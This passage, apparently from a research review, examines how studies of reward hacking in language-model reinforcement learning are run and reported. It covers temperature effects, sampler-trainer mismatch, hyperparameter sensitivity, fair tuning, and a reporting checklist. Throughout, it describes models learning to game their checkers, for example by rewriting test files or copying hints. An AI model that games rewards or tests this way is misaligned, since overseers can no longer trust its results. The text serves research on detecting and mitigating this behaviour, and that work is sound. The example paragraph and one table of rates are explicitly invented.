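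*Long-MDR* (2026), which trains research agents, intervenes only when entropy keeps falling while reward plateaus. It returns to a checkpoint from before the collapse and resumes with a stronger entropy bonus and a lower learning rate. Waiting for a plateau avoids disturbing a policy that is losing entropy because it is converging on good answers. But reward also rises as a hack becomes more common in the policy's outputs, so the method might not intervene until the hack dominates them, and the earlier checkpoint could already contain it. No experiment cited here tests whether this happens.

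In *Look Inward to Explore Outward* (2026), the model learns its own sampling temperature during training from the task reward. This improved reasoning performance over fixed temperatures. But if the reward has a loophole, the model could also learn temperatures that help it exploit the loophole more reliably. There would also be no single training temperature to report.

Entropy sometimes rises during training instead of collapsing. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026) trained small Llama and Qwen models as agents for household, shopping and search tasks, and found that entropy often rose sharply late in training, after reward had levelled off. In the shopping task, the Llama model's reward then dropped abruptly. If hacking fell at the same time, the cause could be a general breakdown in the model's behaviour rather than a countermeasure.

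### Whether the trainer uses the same probabilities

The training software must recalculate the probability of each sampled token before updating the policy. It can divide the logits by the temperature τ, as the sampler did, or use the raw logits. If it uses the raw logits, the pipeline samples from one distribution and optimizes another. Yang and colleagues point out this mismatch in methods that change only the rollout temperature, but they did not measure its effect on reward hacking.

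The effect could be large if the old probabilities in PPO's ratio come from the sampler. In the one-choice example, the sampler at τ = 0.6 gives the hack token a probability of 0.00084%, while the trainer, using raw logits, gives it 0.09%. The ratio is therefore 107 before the policy has changed. If the hack has a positive advantage, clipping sets its gradient to zero, and the policy can't learn the hack even when it samples it. If the advantage is negative, PPO does not clip this ratio, and the update against the hack is 107 times as strong as it should be. Such a pipeline would suppress rare hacks without any countermeasure, but it would also suppress rare correct solutions.

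Many of these errors disappear if the trainer calculates both the old and the new probabilities from raw logits, since the ratio then starts at 1. The KL penalty still depends on whether the trainer divides the logits by the sampling temperature. When the hack's probability rises from 0.09% to 50% at τ = 1, its k1 penalty is 6.3 with raw logits and 11.0 with logits divided by 0.6, so dividing makes the penalty about 1.7 times as large at the same β.

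Sampler and trainer can disagree even when both use the same temperature. Pipelines usually generate rollouts with a fast inference engine, such as vLLM, and calculate gradients with separate software. Both load the same weights, but *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that differences in low-level code, in the order of additions and in numerical precision lead to different probabilities for the same token. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) measures the gap at each token as

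δ_t = log π_train(a_t | s_t) − log π_rollout(a_t | s_t)

Small gaps can add up over long answers. If δ_t varied independently from token to token with a standard deviation of 0.01, the gap for a 5,000-token answer would have a standard deviation of 0.71, enough to change the answer's probability by a factor of two. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) cites earlier work finding that sudden increases in the divergence between the two programs contributed to instability and collapse under GRPO.

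PPO's clipping does not fix the mismatch between the trainer's and the sampler's token probabilities. *QaRL* (2026) explains that the correction needs a separate weight in addition to PPO's ratio between the new and old policies. This weight is the trainer's probability for a token divided by the sampler's. Some methods cap it, and others discard answers where it is too large. *FP8-RL* (2026) describes ways to reduce the mismatch itself, including making the trainer's and sampler's calculations match exactly and using a number format with smaller rounding errors.

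These sources discuss stability and performance, not hacking rates. Discarding answers with large weights could also remove early hacks, if numerical errors are relatively larger for rare tokens. A developer could then mistake this numerical correction for a countermeasure against reward hacking.

The experimenter can detect both kinds of mismatch before the first update by generating a batch of rollouts and comparing the two programs' log-probabilities for the same tokens. In the one-choice example, omitting the temperature produces a gap of 4.7 on the hack token and almost none on the honest token.

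### Testing a trained model at several temperatures

The evaluation temperature can change the hacking rate without any further training. *Countdown-Code* measured this for two models that had learned to hack its arithmetic puzzles. At temperature τ = 0 (greedy decoding), the model always picks the most likely token.

| Model | Training | Hacking rate at τ = 0 | Hacking rate at τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
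| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Supervised examples, then reinforcement learning | 96.3% | 85.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning only | 60.7% | 60.0% |

The paper's explanation is that supervised examples followed by reinforcement learning concentrate the model's probability on one stereotyped hack, while reinforcement learning alone leaves its answers more varied. The figures could instead mean that the 3B model is the more predictable of the two on any given prompt. A model that has an 85% chance of hacking each prompt, through a single choice of token, would hack 100% of the time under greedy decoding. A model that always hacks on 60% of prompts and never on the rest would have the same rate at every temperature. Random errors at τ = 1 could also spoil some of the 7B model's hacks. Hacking rates for individual prompts would help separate these explanations.

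Greedy decoding can greatly exaggerate a countermeasure's effect or hide it. Suppose that a hack depends on one choice, and a countermeasure lowers its probability from 70% to 30% on every prompt. The measured rate falls from 80% to 20% at τ = 0.6, but from 100% to zero under greedy decoding. If another countermeasure lowers the probability from 95% to 60%, the measured rate under greedy decoding stays at 100%.

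Top-p can have a similar effect. Yang and colleagues tested their models with top-p at 0.7. At that setting, the model in this example would never produce the hack if its probability were 25%.

Differences between temperatures may also grow during training. In preliminary experiments on mathematics, Zhou, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Stability-Exploration Dilemma*, found that evaluation temperature significantly affected accuracy and that the effect grew stronger as training progressed. They note that papers often don't report the evaluation temperature, so they tested every model at temperatures from 0.1 to 1.5 and averaged the results.

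An average over temperatures is fairer than a rate at one arbitrarily chosen temperature, but it could hide a hack that appears only at one end of the range. Papers on hacking should report the rate at each temperature, for example at 0, 0.6 and 1, plus the training temperature if it differs. The rate at the training temperature, with the same top-p, shows how the policy behaved when it earned its reward. *Linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* makes this point about task scores. Before training, its model scored 0.69 with greedy decoding but 0.50 when sampled at τ = 0.9, and GRPO learns from the sampled answers.

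## Do countermeasures keep their effect when the algorithm or settings change?

A countermeasure is useful to other developers only if it still works in their pipelines, which will differ from the one it was tested in. Researchers rarely test a countermeasure with more than one algorithm. More often they keep the algorithm and vary one setting, or repeat the experiment from another starting model. The widest test so far uses a model small enough to train hundreds of times without a GPU. In that test, changing only the learning rate could make a countermeasure amplify a hack it had suppressed.

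### Hacks that work on one prompt and hacks that work on all

In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen trained a transformer with about 100,000 parameters to multiply single digits. With only 64 problems and 100 possible answers, they could calculate the exact probability of every answer. For each problem, the checker accepted the right answer and one wrong answer.

They measured hacking directly with the hack fraction, the probability that an accepted answer is wrong, averaged over problems. It was 0.128 before reinforcement learning. They averaged over problems because pooling all accepted answers can mislead. In this environment, the wrong share of the pooled answers can rise by 0.057 even if the ratio of wrong to right answers stays the same on every problem, because problems that the model rarely solved begin to contribute more accepted answers.

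The variable u, called universality, is the share of problems on which the checker accepts the same wrong answer. At u = 1/64, each problem has its own accepted wrong answer, while at u = 1 the checker accepts the same wrong answer (say, 97) on every problem. The checker's error rate is the same at every u.

At the closed-form optimum under a KL penalty, the hack fraction would keep its starting value. Actual training departs from this because all problems share the same weights. Suppose the policy passes the checker with probability V on every problem and gives the wrong answer 97 equally often on each. Where the checker accepts 97, its advantage is 1 − V, and where the checker rejects it, its advantage is −V. An update on one problem also changes how often the policy answers 97 on the others, so the overall push on that answer is proportional to

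u(1 − V) − (1 − u)V = u − V

V starts at about 0.475. Subtracting it from the pass rate gives a wrong answer that passes on 60% of problems an average training signal of +0.125, and one that passes on 10% a signal of −0.375. Because V rises during training, a hack can become more common early in training and less common later. These effects across problems would disappear if each problem had its own model.

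In practice, the policy gives the wrong answer more often on some problems than on others. Li, Pandey and Chen therefore replace u with an effective value that gives more weight to problems where the policy often gives that answer and where updates carry over strongly to other problems. They caution that other effects of sharing are about as large, so the formula suggests a direction but does not predict where suppression turns into amplification.

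With exact gradients and the Adam optimizer, the hack fraction after training was 0.025 at u = 1/64 and 0.160 at u = 1. The result at u = 1 is not reliably above the starting value, since the ten seeds ranged from 0.02 to 0.56. When each problem had its own copy of the network, the hack fraction almost stopped depending on u, which is good evidence that sharing the network across problems causes the dependence.

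### The learning rate matters as much as the algorithm

Li, Pandey and Chen repeated the experiment with sampled GRPO and with plain gradient descent (SGD), at several learning rates. The table shows the average change in the hack fraction, excluding learning rates at which training diverged.

| Training | Learning rate | Change at u = 1/64 | Change at u = 1 | Final reward at u = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
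| Exact gradient, Adam | 0.0003 | −0.103 | −0.051 | 0.997 |
| | 0.001 | −0.102 | +0.028 | 1.000 |
| | 0.003 | −0.098 | +0.600 | 1.000 |
| | 0.01 | +0.210 | +0.869 | 1.000 |
| Sampled GRPO | 0.0003 | −0.102 | −0.032 | 0.996 |
| | 0.001 | −0.098 | +0.623 | 0.998 |
| | 0.003 | −0.077 | +0.869 | 1.000 |
| Plain SGD | 0.3 | −0.077 | +0.867 | 0.987 |
| | 1 | +0.153 | +0.771 | 0.906 |

In every row, hacking ends higher at u = 1 than at u = 1/64, so the direction of the effect held.

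Suppression turned into amplification at u = 0.27 under GRPO but at 0.07 under SGD. This difference may not be due to the algorithm, because the learning rate was selected separately for each one. GRPO at its lowest learning rate suppressed the hack on average even at u = 1, while SGD at a learning rate of 1 amplified it even at u = 1/64. The GRPO version also lacked the clipping and KL penalty of a normal pipeline.

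Under Adam at u = 1, the final reward was 1.000 at learning rates of both 0.001 and 0.003, but the hack fraction rose by 0.028 at the lower rate and 0.600 at the higher one. A developer would not have seen this difference by looking at the reward. Li, Pandey and Chen chose the smallest learning rate whose final reward was within 0.001 of the best. If they had chosen the largest, they would have reported strong amplification.

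The KL penalty pulled the hack fraction back towards its starting value, which did not always help. At u = 1/64, training without a penalty suppressed the hack, but adding a penalty with β = 0.3 removed that benefit entirely and cut accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821.

They also tested repairing the checker as a countermeasure. For this test, the checker's errors included one wrong answer that passed on all 64 problems and 64 others that each passed on only one. One repair removed the first kind of error and another removed the second, so each eliminated 64 pairs of problem and accepted wrong answer. Accuracy after training was 98.7% with the first repair and 90.9% with the second. When they tripled the learning rate, the first repair was still better, and its lead grew from 8 percentage points to 38.

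These results may not transfer to language models, where a hack is usually a strategy rather than one fixed string. Li, Pandey and Chen offer an untested hypothesis for why studies of language models disagree about whether training amplifies hacking: the hacks differ in universality, meaning whether the same hack works on every problem. Rewriting the test file, as in *Countdown-Code*, works on every problem, while the gaps in a thin test suite differ from problem to problem.

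### What a test of one setting can show

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, vary several settings around one method. They assume that hacking often begins when an error in the reward model flips the sign of an advantage, so that training reinforces a bad answer. The reward model's last layer multiplies a list of features h by weights w. For answer j, the smallest change in w that flips the sign of its advantage is

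Δ_j = |A_j| / ‖h_j − h̄‖

where h̄ is the average of the features over the group. A small Δ_j means that the sign is fragile. The method multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ_j, which shrinks the update for fragile answers and reverses it when Δ_j is below ε. They set ε so that the update reverses for a fixed share of each batch, and they tried shares from 10% to 50%.

The derivation is exact for Dr. GRPO, where the advantage is a linear function of w. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which depends on w, so Ono and colleagues offer only an approximation for it, and another for PPO. Dividing by a positive number cannot change a sign, so Δ_j still shows exactly when the advantage changes sign under GRPO, but the derivation no longer justifies the multiplier 1 − ε/Δ_j. This follows from the formulas, but the main experiments all use Dr. GRPO, so they do not show whether the method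 works with GRPO.

The next table shows the percentage of Pythia 1B's summaries that a larger "gold" reward model scored higher than a human-written summary. This measures quality rather than hacking itself, but in the Dr. GRPO runs the proxy reward kept rising while the gold reward collapsed, which is good evidence of hacking.

| Setting | Dr. GRPO | With the method | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment, 8 rollouts per prompt | 21.0 | 60.0 | 39.0 |
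| 4 rollouts | 26.2 | 54.7 | 28.5 |
| 16 rollouts | 23.2 | 57.4 | 34.2 |
| Best checkpoint instead of the last | 55.8 | 62.1 | 6.3 |
| Reward model retrained during the run | 57.6 | 62.3 | 4.7 |

The number of rollouts made little difference, but the stopping point and the reward model mattered a lot. Most of the gain comes from preventing a late collapse, which a developer who could reliably identify the best checkpoint could also avoid by stopping early. The benefit also depends on the model being trained and on β. For summaries by Qwen2.5 1.5B, the score was 66.9% without the method and 66.0% with it. For Pythia 1B at β = 0.001, the gold reward collapsed with or without the method.

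The language-model experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* varies the seed and the starting model instead. Moya, Thornley and Lin trained Qwen2-0.5B to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits, but the checker looked only at the final pair. Every prompt contained a hint with a wrong beginning and a correct ending, so the model could hack the checker by copying the hint.

Their countermeasure uses audits, which show whether an accepted answer is correct. After each GRPO step, it estimates from the audits which change to the weights would make hacks rarer, then applies that change. A refined version, projected audit correction, first removes the part of the change that would affect how often the checker accepts answers.

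The experiment used five seeds from each of two starting checkpoints. Training with GRPO alone left almost no correct answers from either checkpoint, while adding projected audit correction resulted in 98.1% and 97.2% correct answers. The correction reduced hacking in all ten runs. Auditing only a quarter of the accepted answers, about 72 per run, still resulted in 95.2% correct answers.

This is strong evidence that the result does not depend on the seed, but the two checkpoints were quite similar. Both began with about 31% of answers correct, and hacks made up 61% and 56% of their accepted answers. In a simpler simulation, Moya, Thornley and Lin found that the starting share of hacks could determine whether hacking appeared at all. Correctness fell throughout when half of the accepted answers were hacks at the start, but kept rising when a tenth were. The countermeasure might therefore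 have had little hacking to prevent if the checkpoint had started with few hacks. All the language-model runs used GRPO without a KL penalty, so they do not test other algorithms.

Which version of the correction works better depends on when training stops. After five rounds from the second checkpoint, the projected version reached 85.0% correct answers and the simpler one 65.6%. After 20 rounds, the simpler version was slightly better, with 98.4% correct compared with 97.2%.

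Their theory also suggests why some countermeasures may not transfer. A checker might accept two groups of answers, A and B, equally, even though A contains the hacks in one environment and B contains them in another. The training program observes the same things in both environments, but a regularizer that makes A rarer reduces hacking in the first and removes honest solutions in the second. No method that uses only the checker's verdicts and the policy can guarantee fewer hacks without losing correct answers in some environment. Such methods can still work where hacks have a recognizable property, such as being far from the reference model, but researchers have to check for that property again in each new environment.

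### Is one configuration for every method fair?

*Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same configuration for every method unless otherwise stated. The team trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics with a loophole in the prompt, at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and β = 0.001. Their method first trains briefly on clean examples to find the main directions in which the weights move. During reinforcement learning, it keeps only the part of each gradient that lies along those directions.

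They measured true reward with the loophole removed.

| Method | Peak | After one epoch | After two epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| Gradient regularization | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| Sharpness-aware minimization, which also seeks flat optima | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Projection, 1 direction | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Projection, 5 directions | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
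| Projection, 10 directions | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

Using a shared configuration is a fair test of whether adding the projection helps this particular pipeline. It is less fair for ranking the projection against gradient regularization, which prevented a hack in other experiments after its developers had tuned it. Gradient regularization may be the weaker method, or this learning rate and regularization strength may not have suited it. Deng, Huang and colleagues report no hyperparameter search that would distinguish these explanations.

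The learning rate could favour the projection in another way. Ordinary training reached a proxy reward of nearly 0.9 within about 50 steps, and a lower learning rate might have delayed this. The projection discards part of every gradient, so it may act somewhat like a lower learning rate, although an optimizer such as Adam would undo some of that effect. Running ordinary training at several lower rates would test this. The projection also benefits from clean examples, so a second control would add those examples to ordinary training.

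Tuning every method separately can favor the methods that get more attempts. Ono and colleagues tried six values of β for Dr. GRPO on the two smallest models and six settings of their own method, but only four settings for one competing method and three for another. They did not have the compute to vary β on the larger models. They chose the settings by gold-model win rate on the same prompts they used for evaluation.

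Even when all settings are equally good, the best of several attempts looks better than average by luck. If runs vary with a standard deviation of 5 points, the best of six is expected to score 6.3 points above average, and the best of three 4.2 points. Luck of this size cannot explain a gain of 39 points, but it could explain the method's 1.3-point lead over Dr. GRPO on summaries by Qwen2.5 3B.

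The best approach is to give each method an equal tuning budget, counted in both full runs and GPU-hours, since some methods need more computation per step. Research on automatic tuning already does this. *Automatic Configuration of LLM Post-Training Pipelines* (2026) allows 15 evaluations for every method that searches step by step, and *LLMZero* (2026) gives random search and grid search eight full runs each, which use about as many GPU-hours in total as its own method. The selected settings should then be tested on new seeds, as in *FSPO* (2026), which selects settings on three calibration seeds and evaluates them on three others.

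Equal tuning budgets do not help if the range of values searched is wrong for one method. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026), which does not cover language models, compares how often settings fall near the edge of their range in the best runs and in all runs. The typical difference was only 0.1 percentage points, so the ranges were probably wide enough. If the best KL coefficient β in a hacking study is the largest one tried, the KL baseline needs more runs with larger values.

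All methods also need the same selection rule. A small set of answers with trusted labels would work better for this than the proxy reward, which should not be used because it was identical in multiplication runs with very different amounts of hacking. If a countermeasure uses audits or clean examples, the other methods should have access to the same labels during tuning.

### A two-by-two test

Most teams don't have enough compute to test every combination. *FSPO* reports 9.6 GPU-hours for each GRPO run with a 3B model. Suppose a team tested three algorithms and five implementation details with three values each, using five seeds for every combination, both with and without a countermeasure. That would take 7,290 runs. If every run took 9.6 GPU-hours, the total would be about 70,000 GPU-hours, or eight years on one GPU.

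A smaller design tests two algorithms and two values of the implementation detail most suspected of affecting the result. Running each combination with and without the countermeasure, on five seeds, takes 40 runs and 384 GPU-hours. Tuning each algorithm both with and without the countermeasure takes eight runs per case, which brings the total to 72 runs and 691 GPU-hours. The environment should be one where the baseline reliably hacks, such as the overwrite-tests benchmark.

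Researchers can choose which detail to vary based on how the countermeasure works. They might vary the division by the standard deviation when testing a penalty on flagged answers, or the learning rate when testing a method that slows changes to the policy. The hacking rates below are invented to show how to read the result for one algorithm.

| Invented hacking rates | Low learning rate | High learning rate |
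|---|---|---|
| Without countermeasure | 60% | 80% |
| With countermeasure | 10% | 70% |
| Reduction | 50 points | 10 points |

The difference between the two reductions, 40 points, is the interaction, which measures how much the countermeasure's effect depends on the learning rate. The average reduction, 30 points, doesn't match either column. If the reductions were 50 and 45 points, the interaction would be only 5 points, and the countermeasure would look robust to the change in learning rate.

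The hacking rates with and without the countermeasure matter in both setups, because a low baseline in one can create an interaction by itself. Suppose the countermeasure lowers hacking from 80% to 20% in one setup and from 20% to 5% in the other. The interaction is 45 percentage points, the difference between the two drops, even though the countermeasure removes three quarters of the hacking in both setups.

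Interactions also need more runs than simple effects. If runs in each cell have a standard deviation s and there are n of them, the standard errors are

reduction in one column: s · √(2/n)

interaction: 2s / √n

If half the runs show no hacking and the other half reach a hacking rate of 50%, s is 25 points. With five seeds, the standard error is then 16 points for a reduction and 22 for the interaction, so the hypothetical 40-point interaction could still be due to chance. If the second algorithm shows a similar pattern, averaging the interaction over both algorithms lowers its standard error to 16 points and makes chance a much less likely explanation. Five seeds are too few to tell whether the interaction differs between the algorithms, unless the difference is very large.

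The experimenter also has to decide whether to retune when the detail changes. Keeping the tuned settings shows what a developer would get by adopting the countermeasure without further work. Retuning in every cell shows whether the countermeasure can be made to work there, but takes another 32 runs.

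## Which details must a countermeasure paper report?

No paper can list every setting of an RLHF run, and readers don't need most of them. They need the settings that could change what the result means. A paper must report a detail if moving it from one customary value to another could do any of the following:

- remove hacking from the baseline
- change the countermeasure's strength by more than the usual difference between seeds
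- reverse the countermeasure's effect.

A customary value is one that other developers use in similar experiments. Customary learning rates vary widely. Wong and colleagues trained a 4B model on the overwrite-tests benchmark at 7 × 10⁻⁵, while *Countdown-Code* trained its 7B and 8B models at 3 × 10⁻⁶. The two rates differ by a factor of 23, even though both used LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. In experiments with a tiny multiplication model, tripling the learning rate turned a negligible rise in hacking into a large one. The learning rate therefore meets the criterion, but the constants of the Adam optimizer do not, because developers rarely change them.

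Almost any setting could matter somewhere, so "could" here covers only settings whose effect has been measured or derived from how the pipeline works.

A countermeasure paper must always report any detail that differs between the baseline and the treated runs, even if it looks harmless, because that detail may have caused part of the measured difference.

### The details and the evidence for them

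In the table, "direct" evidence comes from an experiment that varied the detail, or followed it through a run, and measured hacking. "Indirect" evidence comes from experiments that measured reward, answer quality, accuracy or stability, and "theoretical" evidence comes from a derivation alone. Essential details belong in the paper or its appendix. Advisable details help readers explain a surprising result. Released code is enough for the rest.

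| Detail | What to state | Reason | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL coefficient | β for every run, even if zero, and the values tried | Affects how soon hacking starts and how openly the model reasons about it | Direct | Essential |
| KL formula and place | k1, k2 or k3, in the reward or the loss, and on which tokens | Some combinations apply no penalty or push the wrong way | Indirect | Essential |
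| Starting and reference models | The checkpoint used for each, and any resets or averaging | A few hacks in the supervised data can seed hacking; resets can reduce it | Direct for the start, indirect for the reference | Essential |
| Reward scale | The size of each reward and penalty, any rescaling or clipping, and whether it comes before the KL penalty | Sets the effective β and decides which reward dominates | Direct for several rewards, indirect for one | Essential |
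| Advantage normalization | What the pipeline subtracts and divides by, and over which rollouts | Can decide whether a penalty discourages a rare hack | Theoretical; one direct comparison found little difference | Essential for penalties and filters, otherwise advisable |
| Value network | Starting weights, warm-up steps and λ | A bad start can stop learning, which may look like less hacking | Indirect | Essential with PPO |
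| Training temperature | Temperature and top-p, and whether the trainer uses the same temperature | The policy may never sample the hack | Theoretical | Essential |
| Evaluation temperature | Temperature and top-p for every test | Changes the measured hacking rate of a finished model | Direct | Essential |
| Seeds | The number of training runs and the outcome of each | Many runs either stay clean or hack heavily | Direct | Essential |
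| Group size | Prompts per step and rollouts per prompt, as separate numbers | More rollouts bring hacking on sooner; with two, GRPO cancels a diversity bonus | Direct | Essential |
| Learning rate | The rate for each method and the values tried | Can turn suppression of a hack into amplification | Direct, in a very small model | Essential |
| Training length | Number of steps, and when the baseline began to hack | A short run can end before hacking starts | Direct | Essential |
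| Checkpoint selection | The rule, and the result at the last step | An early checkpoint can hide a later collapse | Indirect | Essential |
| Reuse of rollouts | Gradient steps per batch, clipping limits and the age of rollouts | Affects entropy and the gradient of the KL penalty | Indirect | Advisable |
| Loss averaging | Equal weight per token or per answer | May give short hacks more or less weight | Indirect | Advisable |
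| Entropy and drift | Curves of entropy and of KL divergence from the starting model | Shows whether the policy stopped exploring | Indirect | Advisable |
| Low-level settings | Padding, dropout, optimizer constants and numerical precision | Errors here can imitate a hack or destabilize training | Theoretical or indirect | Code |

The case for the training temperature rests on calculation alone, but the possible error is large and stating the temperature takes a few words.

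Thirteen of the entries are essential in at least some experiments, but not all of them apply to every paper. A GRPO paper, for example, has no value network to describe.

### Existing checklists

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, requires a checklist with every submission. Authors must state whether they specify all the training and test details needed to understand the results, including hyperparameters and how they chose them. They must also state whether they report error bars or similar information, and explain what variation the error bars capture. The full experimental details may go in an appendix, the supplementary material or the code.

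The question about error bars is useful for hacking studies because an author who answers it honestly would disclose that an interval reflects variation among thousands of responses from three trained models, not variation between training runs. The question about training details is too general to draw out what readers need to know about the KL penalty. An author who names GRPO, the library and β could answer "yes" in good faith and still leave readers unsure whether the penalty has any effect on average.

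Joelle Pineau, a co-author of *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, led the work on an earlier NeurIPS checklist in 2019. It required authors to report the range of hyperparameters they considered, how they selected the best ones, and the exact number of training and evaluation runs. These details are useful for comparing countermeasures, since unequal tuning can favour one of them. But neither the checklist nor the recommendations of Henderson and colleagues and Hochlehnert and colleagues are specific to reward hacking, so an author can follow them all and still omit how often the untrained model hacks.

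### Six works against the criterion

The table lists what four works on reward hacking report and what their authors released. The first row describes the December 2025 version of the overwrite-tests benchmark.

| Work | In the text | Not in the text | Released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overwrite-tests benchmark | Learning rate, 16 rollouts per prompt, 256 per step, 200 steps, reward sizes, three seeds | β, KL formula, training and evaluation temperatures | Training code with a pinned copy of the veRL library |
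| UK AISI reproduction, by Golechha and colleagues | Algorithm, β, reward weights, seeds for the models trained on documents, hand-picked checkpoints | Key hyperparameters of each run, which the post leaves to the repository | Configurations, environments, data and checkpoints, but no training code |
| *Countdown-Code* | Learning rate, batch size, 8 rollouts per prompt, epochs, evaluation temperatures | β, reference model, training temperature, size of the formatting reward, number of seeds | Environment and the scripts that generated the supervised examples |
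| *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | Learning rates, temperature, 8 rollouts per prompt, search ranges, reward sizes, place of the KL penalty | KL formula and version of the TRL library | Implementation built on TRL |

Wong and colleagues mention that they normalize advantages only in a remark about a run in which the penalty failed, and they give the exact reward sizes in the same passage. Readers need both details to judge the penalty but will miss them if they skip the appendix. The pinned copy of veRL is a strength because it preserves even the defaults that the experimenters never set.

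Golechha and colleagues describe two departures from a plain GRPO run. Their pipeline generates rollouts with a policy that is one step old, and it skips groups whose scores provide no signal. Old rollouts can change the gradient of the KL penalty, and skipped groups reduce the effective batch, so a paper should report both. They built on TRL but withheld the training code because it depends on internal infrastructure. Their repository has a guide for repeating all three training stages with ordinary TRL, and they expect the results to replicate easily that way. If a replication failed, nobody outside the institute could test whether the modified trainer was responsible.

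The hyperparameter table in *Countdown-Code* lists full-parameter training for the 3B and 4B models, LoRA for the 7B and 8B models, and one learning rate for all of them. The main text does not discuss this difference in training method, but it means that any comparison of hacking between the small and large models also compares the two methods. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues suggest that model capacity, architecture and pretraining data explain why some models resist hacking. The training method could also explain it, which readers can recognize only because the paper reports the method used for each model.

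The same table gives a batch size of 32, which could mean prompts or rollouts. With 4,000 problems, five epochs and eight rollouts per prompt, the run takes 625 steps if each batch has 32 prompts and 5,000 if it has 32 rollouts. Hacking emerged within about 100 steps and took over within a few hundred, so 32 prompts seems more likely. Stating both the number of prompts and the number of rollouts per batch would remove the doubt.

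Ackermann and colleagues give the fullest account of the four. For school mathematics, for example, they list a correctness reward of up to 2.0 and formatting rewards that add up to 3.0. Those sizes make it less surprising that an unregularized policy concentrated on format. They also say that the KL penalty is in the loss, but describe the formula only as "the standard KL penalty estimate provided by TRL", so a reader needs the TRL version to identify the formula.

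Ackermann and colleagues also report gradient-penalty strengths inconsistently. They list a search range of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 for the 1.5B chat model, but elsewhere give 0.03 as the best value from the main search. Either the search covered more values than those listed or one of the numbers is wrong. No checklist would have caught this inconsistency, but it matters for judging whether the competing methods were tuned equally.

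In their main text, Ono and colleagues clearly explain details that many papers omit, including how they selected hyperparameters. Their results table also marks which entries use three seeds and which use one. Their own method and Dr. GRPO have three seeds in all six columns, while two of the competing methods have one seed in four of them.

It is harder to tell from that text where the KL penalty is applied. One formula subtracts the penalty from the reward before calculating the advantage, but the formula for the Dr. GRPO advantage, which the method reweights, contains only the reward model's score. Readers have to look beyond the main text to find out whether the penalty is part of the advantage or a separate term. If it is part of the advantage, the method weakens or reverses it for fragile answers, along with the reward, whereas a separate term would keep its full strength.

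*Directional Alignment* gives the learning rate and β that its methods share. The reader also needs to know how the team chose those values, and whether it did so while testing the new method or the baseline.

### A model paragraph

The following paragraph describes an invented experiment with a penalty on flagged hacks. All its numbers are made up.

> All runs trained the public Qwen3-4B checkpoint with GRPO for 400 steps, with 16 prompts per step, 16 rollouts per prompt and one gradient step per batch. Correct formatting earned 0.5 and passing the tests another 3.0. Treated runs subtracted 4.0 from every rollout that the monitor flagged. The monitor caught 92% of hacks and wrongly flagged 8% of honest answers. Each rollout's advantage was its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. A KL penalty on all tokens (k2 in the loss, β = 0.01) kept the policy close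 to the fixed starting checkpoint. Rollouts used a temperature of 1.0 without top-p, and the trainer used the same temperature. At these settings, the untrained model hacked in 9 of 10,000 answers. Tuning runs with three seeds per condition compared learning rates of 1, 3 and 7 × 10⁻⁵, and 3 × 10⁻⁵ gave the highest share of correct answers in an audited sample in every condition. The results come from the last step of runs with ten new seeds per condition. Hacks outnumbered correct answers in nine of the ten baseline runs, starting between steps 85 and 190, and in two of the ten treated runs (p = 0.005). They also did so in eight of ten control runs, which applied the same number of penalties at random. With the loophole closed, treated models solved 29% of test problems, compared with 20% before training. The appendix lists every run's hacking rate at temperatures of 0, 0.6 and 1, and the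 repository contains the configurations and a pinned copy of the training library.

Without running any code, a reader can use this paragraph to check that the baseline had a fair chance of finding the loophole, since the untrained model's hacking rate and the batch size imply a hack about every four steps. The reader can also calculate from the monitor's error rates that the penalty must exceed about 3.6 to make hacks score worse than honest failures on problems the policy can't solve, so a penalty of 4.0 is enough. The random control shows that penalties alone do not explain the improvement.

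### Three objections

Many authors probably ignore long checklists or answer "yes" to every question. A general checklist makes this easy because its questions have to fit every kind of experiment. The example paragraph covers the essential entries for a GRPO run in fewer than 300 words. Most of those entries are numbers that the training program already stores, so a library could print such a paragraph at the end of each run.

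The audit also suggests that paper length is not the main obstacle to reporting these details. The hyperparameter table in *Countdown-Code* lists the LoRA rank, the maximum answer length and the optimizer, but not β. Authors seem willing to fill in a table, and a template that included the missing settings would take little more work than the one they use now.

Released code is often a better record than the paper, as it was for OpenAI's summarization work, but code that relies on a library's defaults doesn't fully specify the experiment unless it also specifies the library version. TRL's default KL coefficient (β) for GRPO was 0.04 when the library introduced the algorithm in early 2025, and later versions changed it to 0. A script that leaves β unset therefore trains with a KL penalty under the earlier versions and without one under the later ones. In UK AISI's experiments, a difference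 of this kind changed how often the model's reasoning admitted to the hack.

Code also doesn't show what the experimenters intended or what they discarded. Golechha and colleagues explain that one of their conditions came about by accident, when a misconfiguration added descriptions of the hacks to the prompts of models that had already learned about them from documents. This would have looked deliberate from the configuration alone. Nor does the final script show that a checkpoint was picked by hand or that someone tried and abandoned other learning rates.

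**A laboratory can meet most of the criterion without publishing its training recipe.** Some production settings are commercially sensitive, and outsiders could not simply rerun a production pipeline even if they knew them. But most of the criterion concerns the comparison between treated and baseline runs. A laboratory can state whether those runs shared all other settings, how many runs it trained, how many of them showed reward hacking, and how it chose the checkpoints. It can also state whether it used a KL penalty and whether the penalty covered the model's reasoning, or give the penalty's coefficient, β, as a range.

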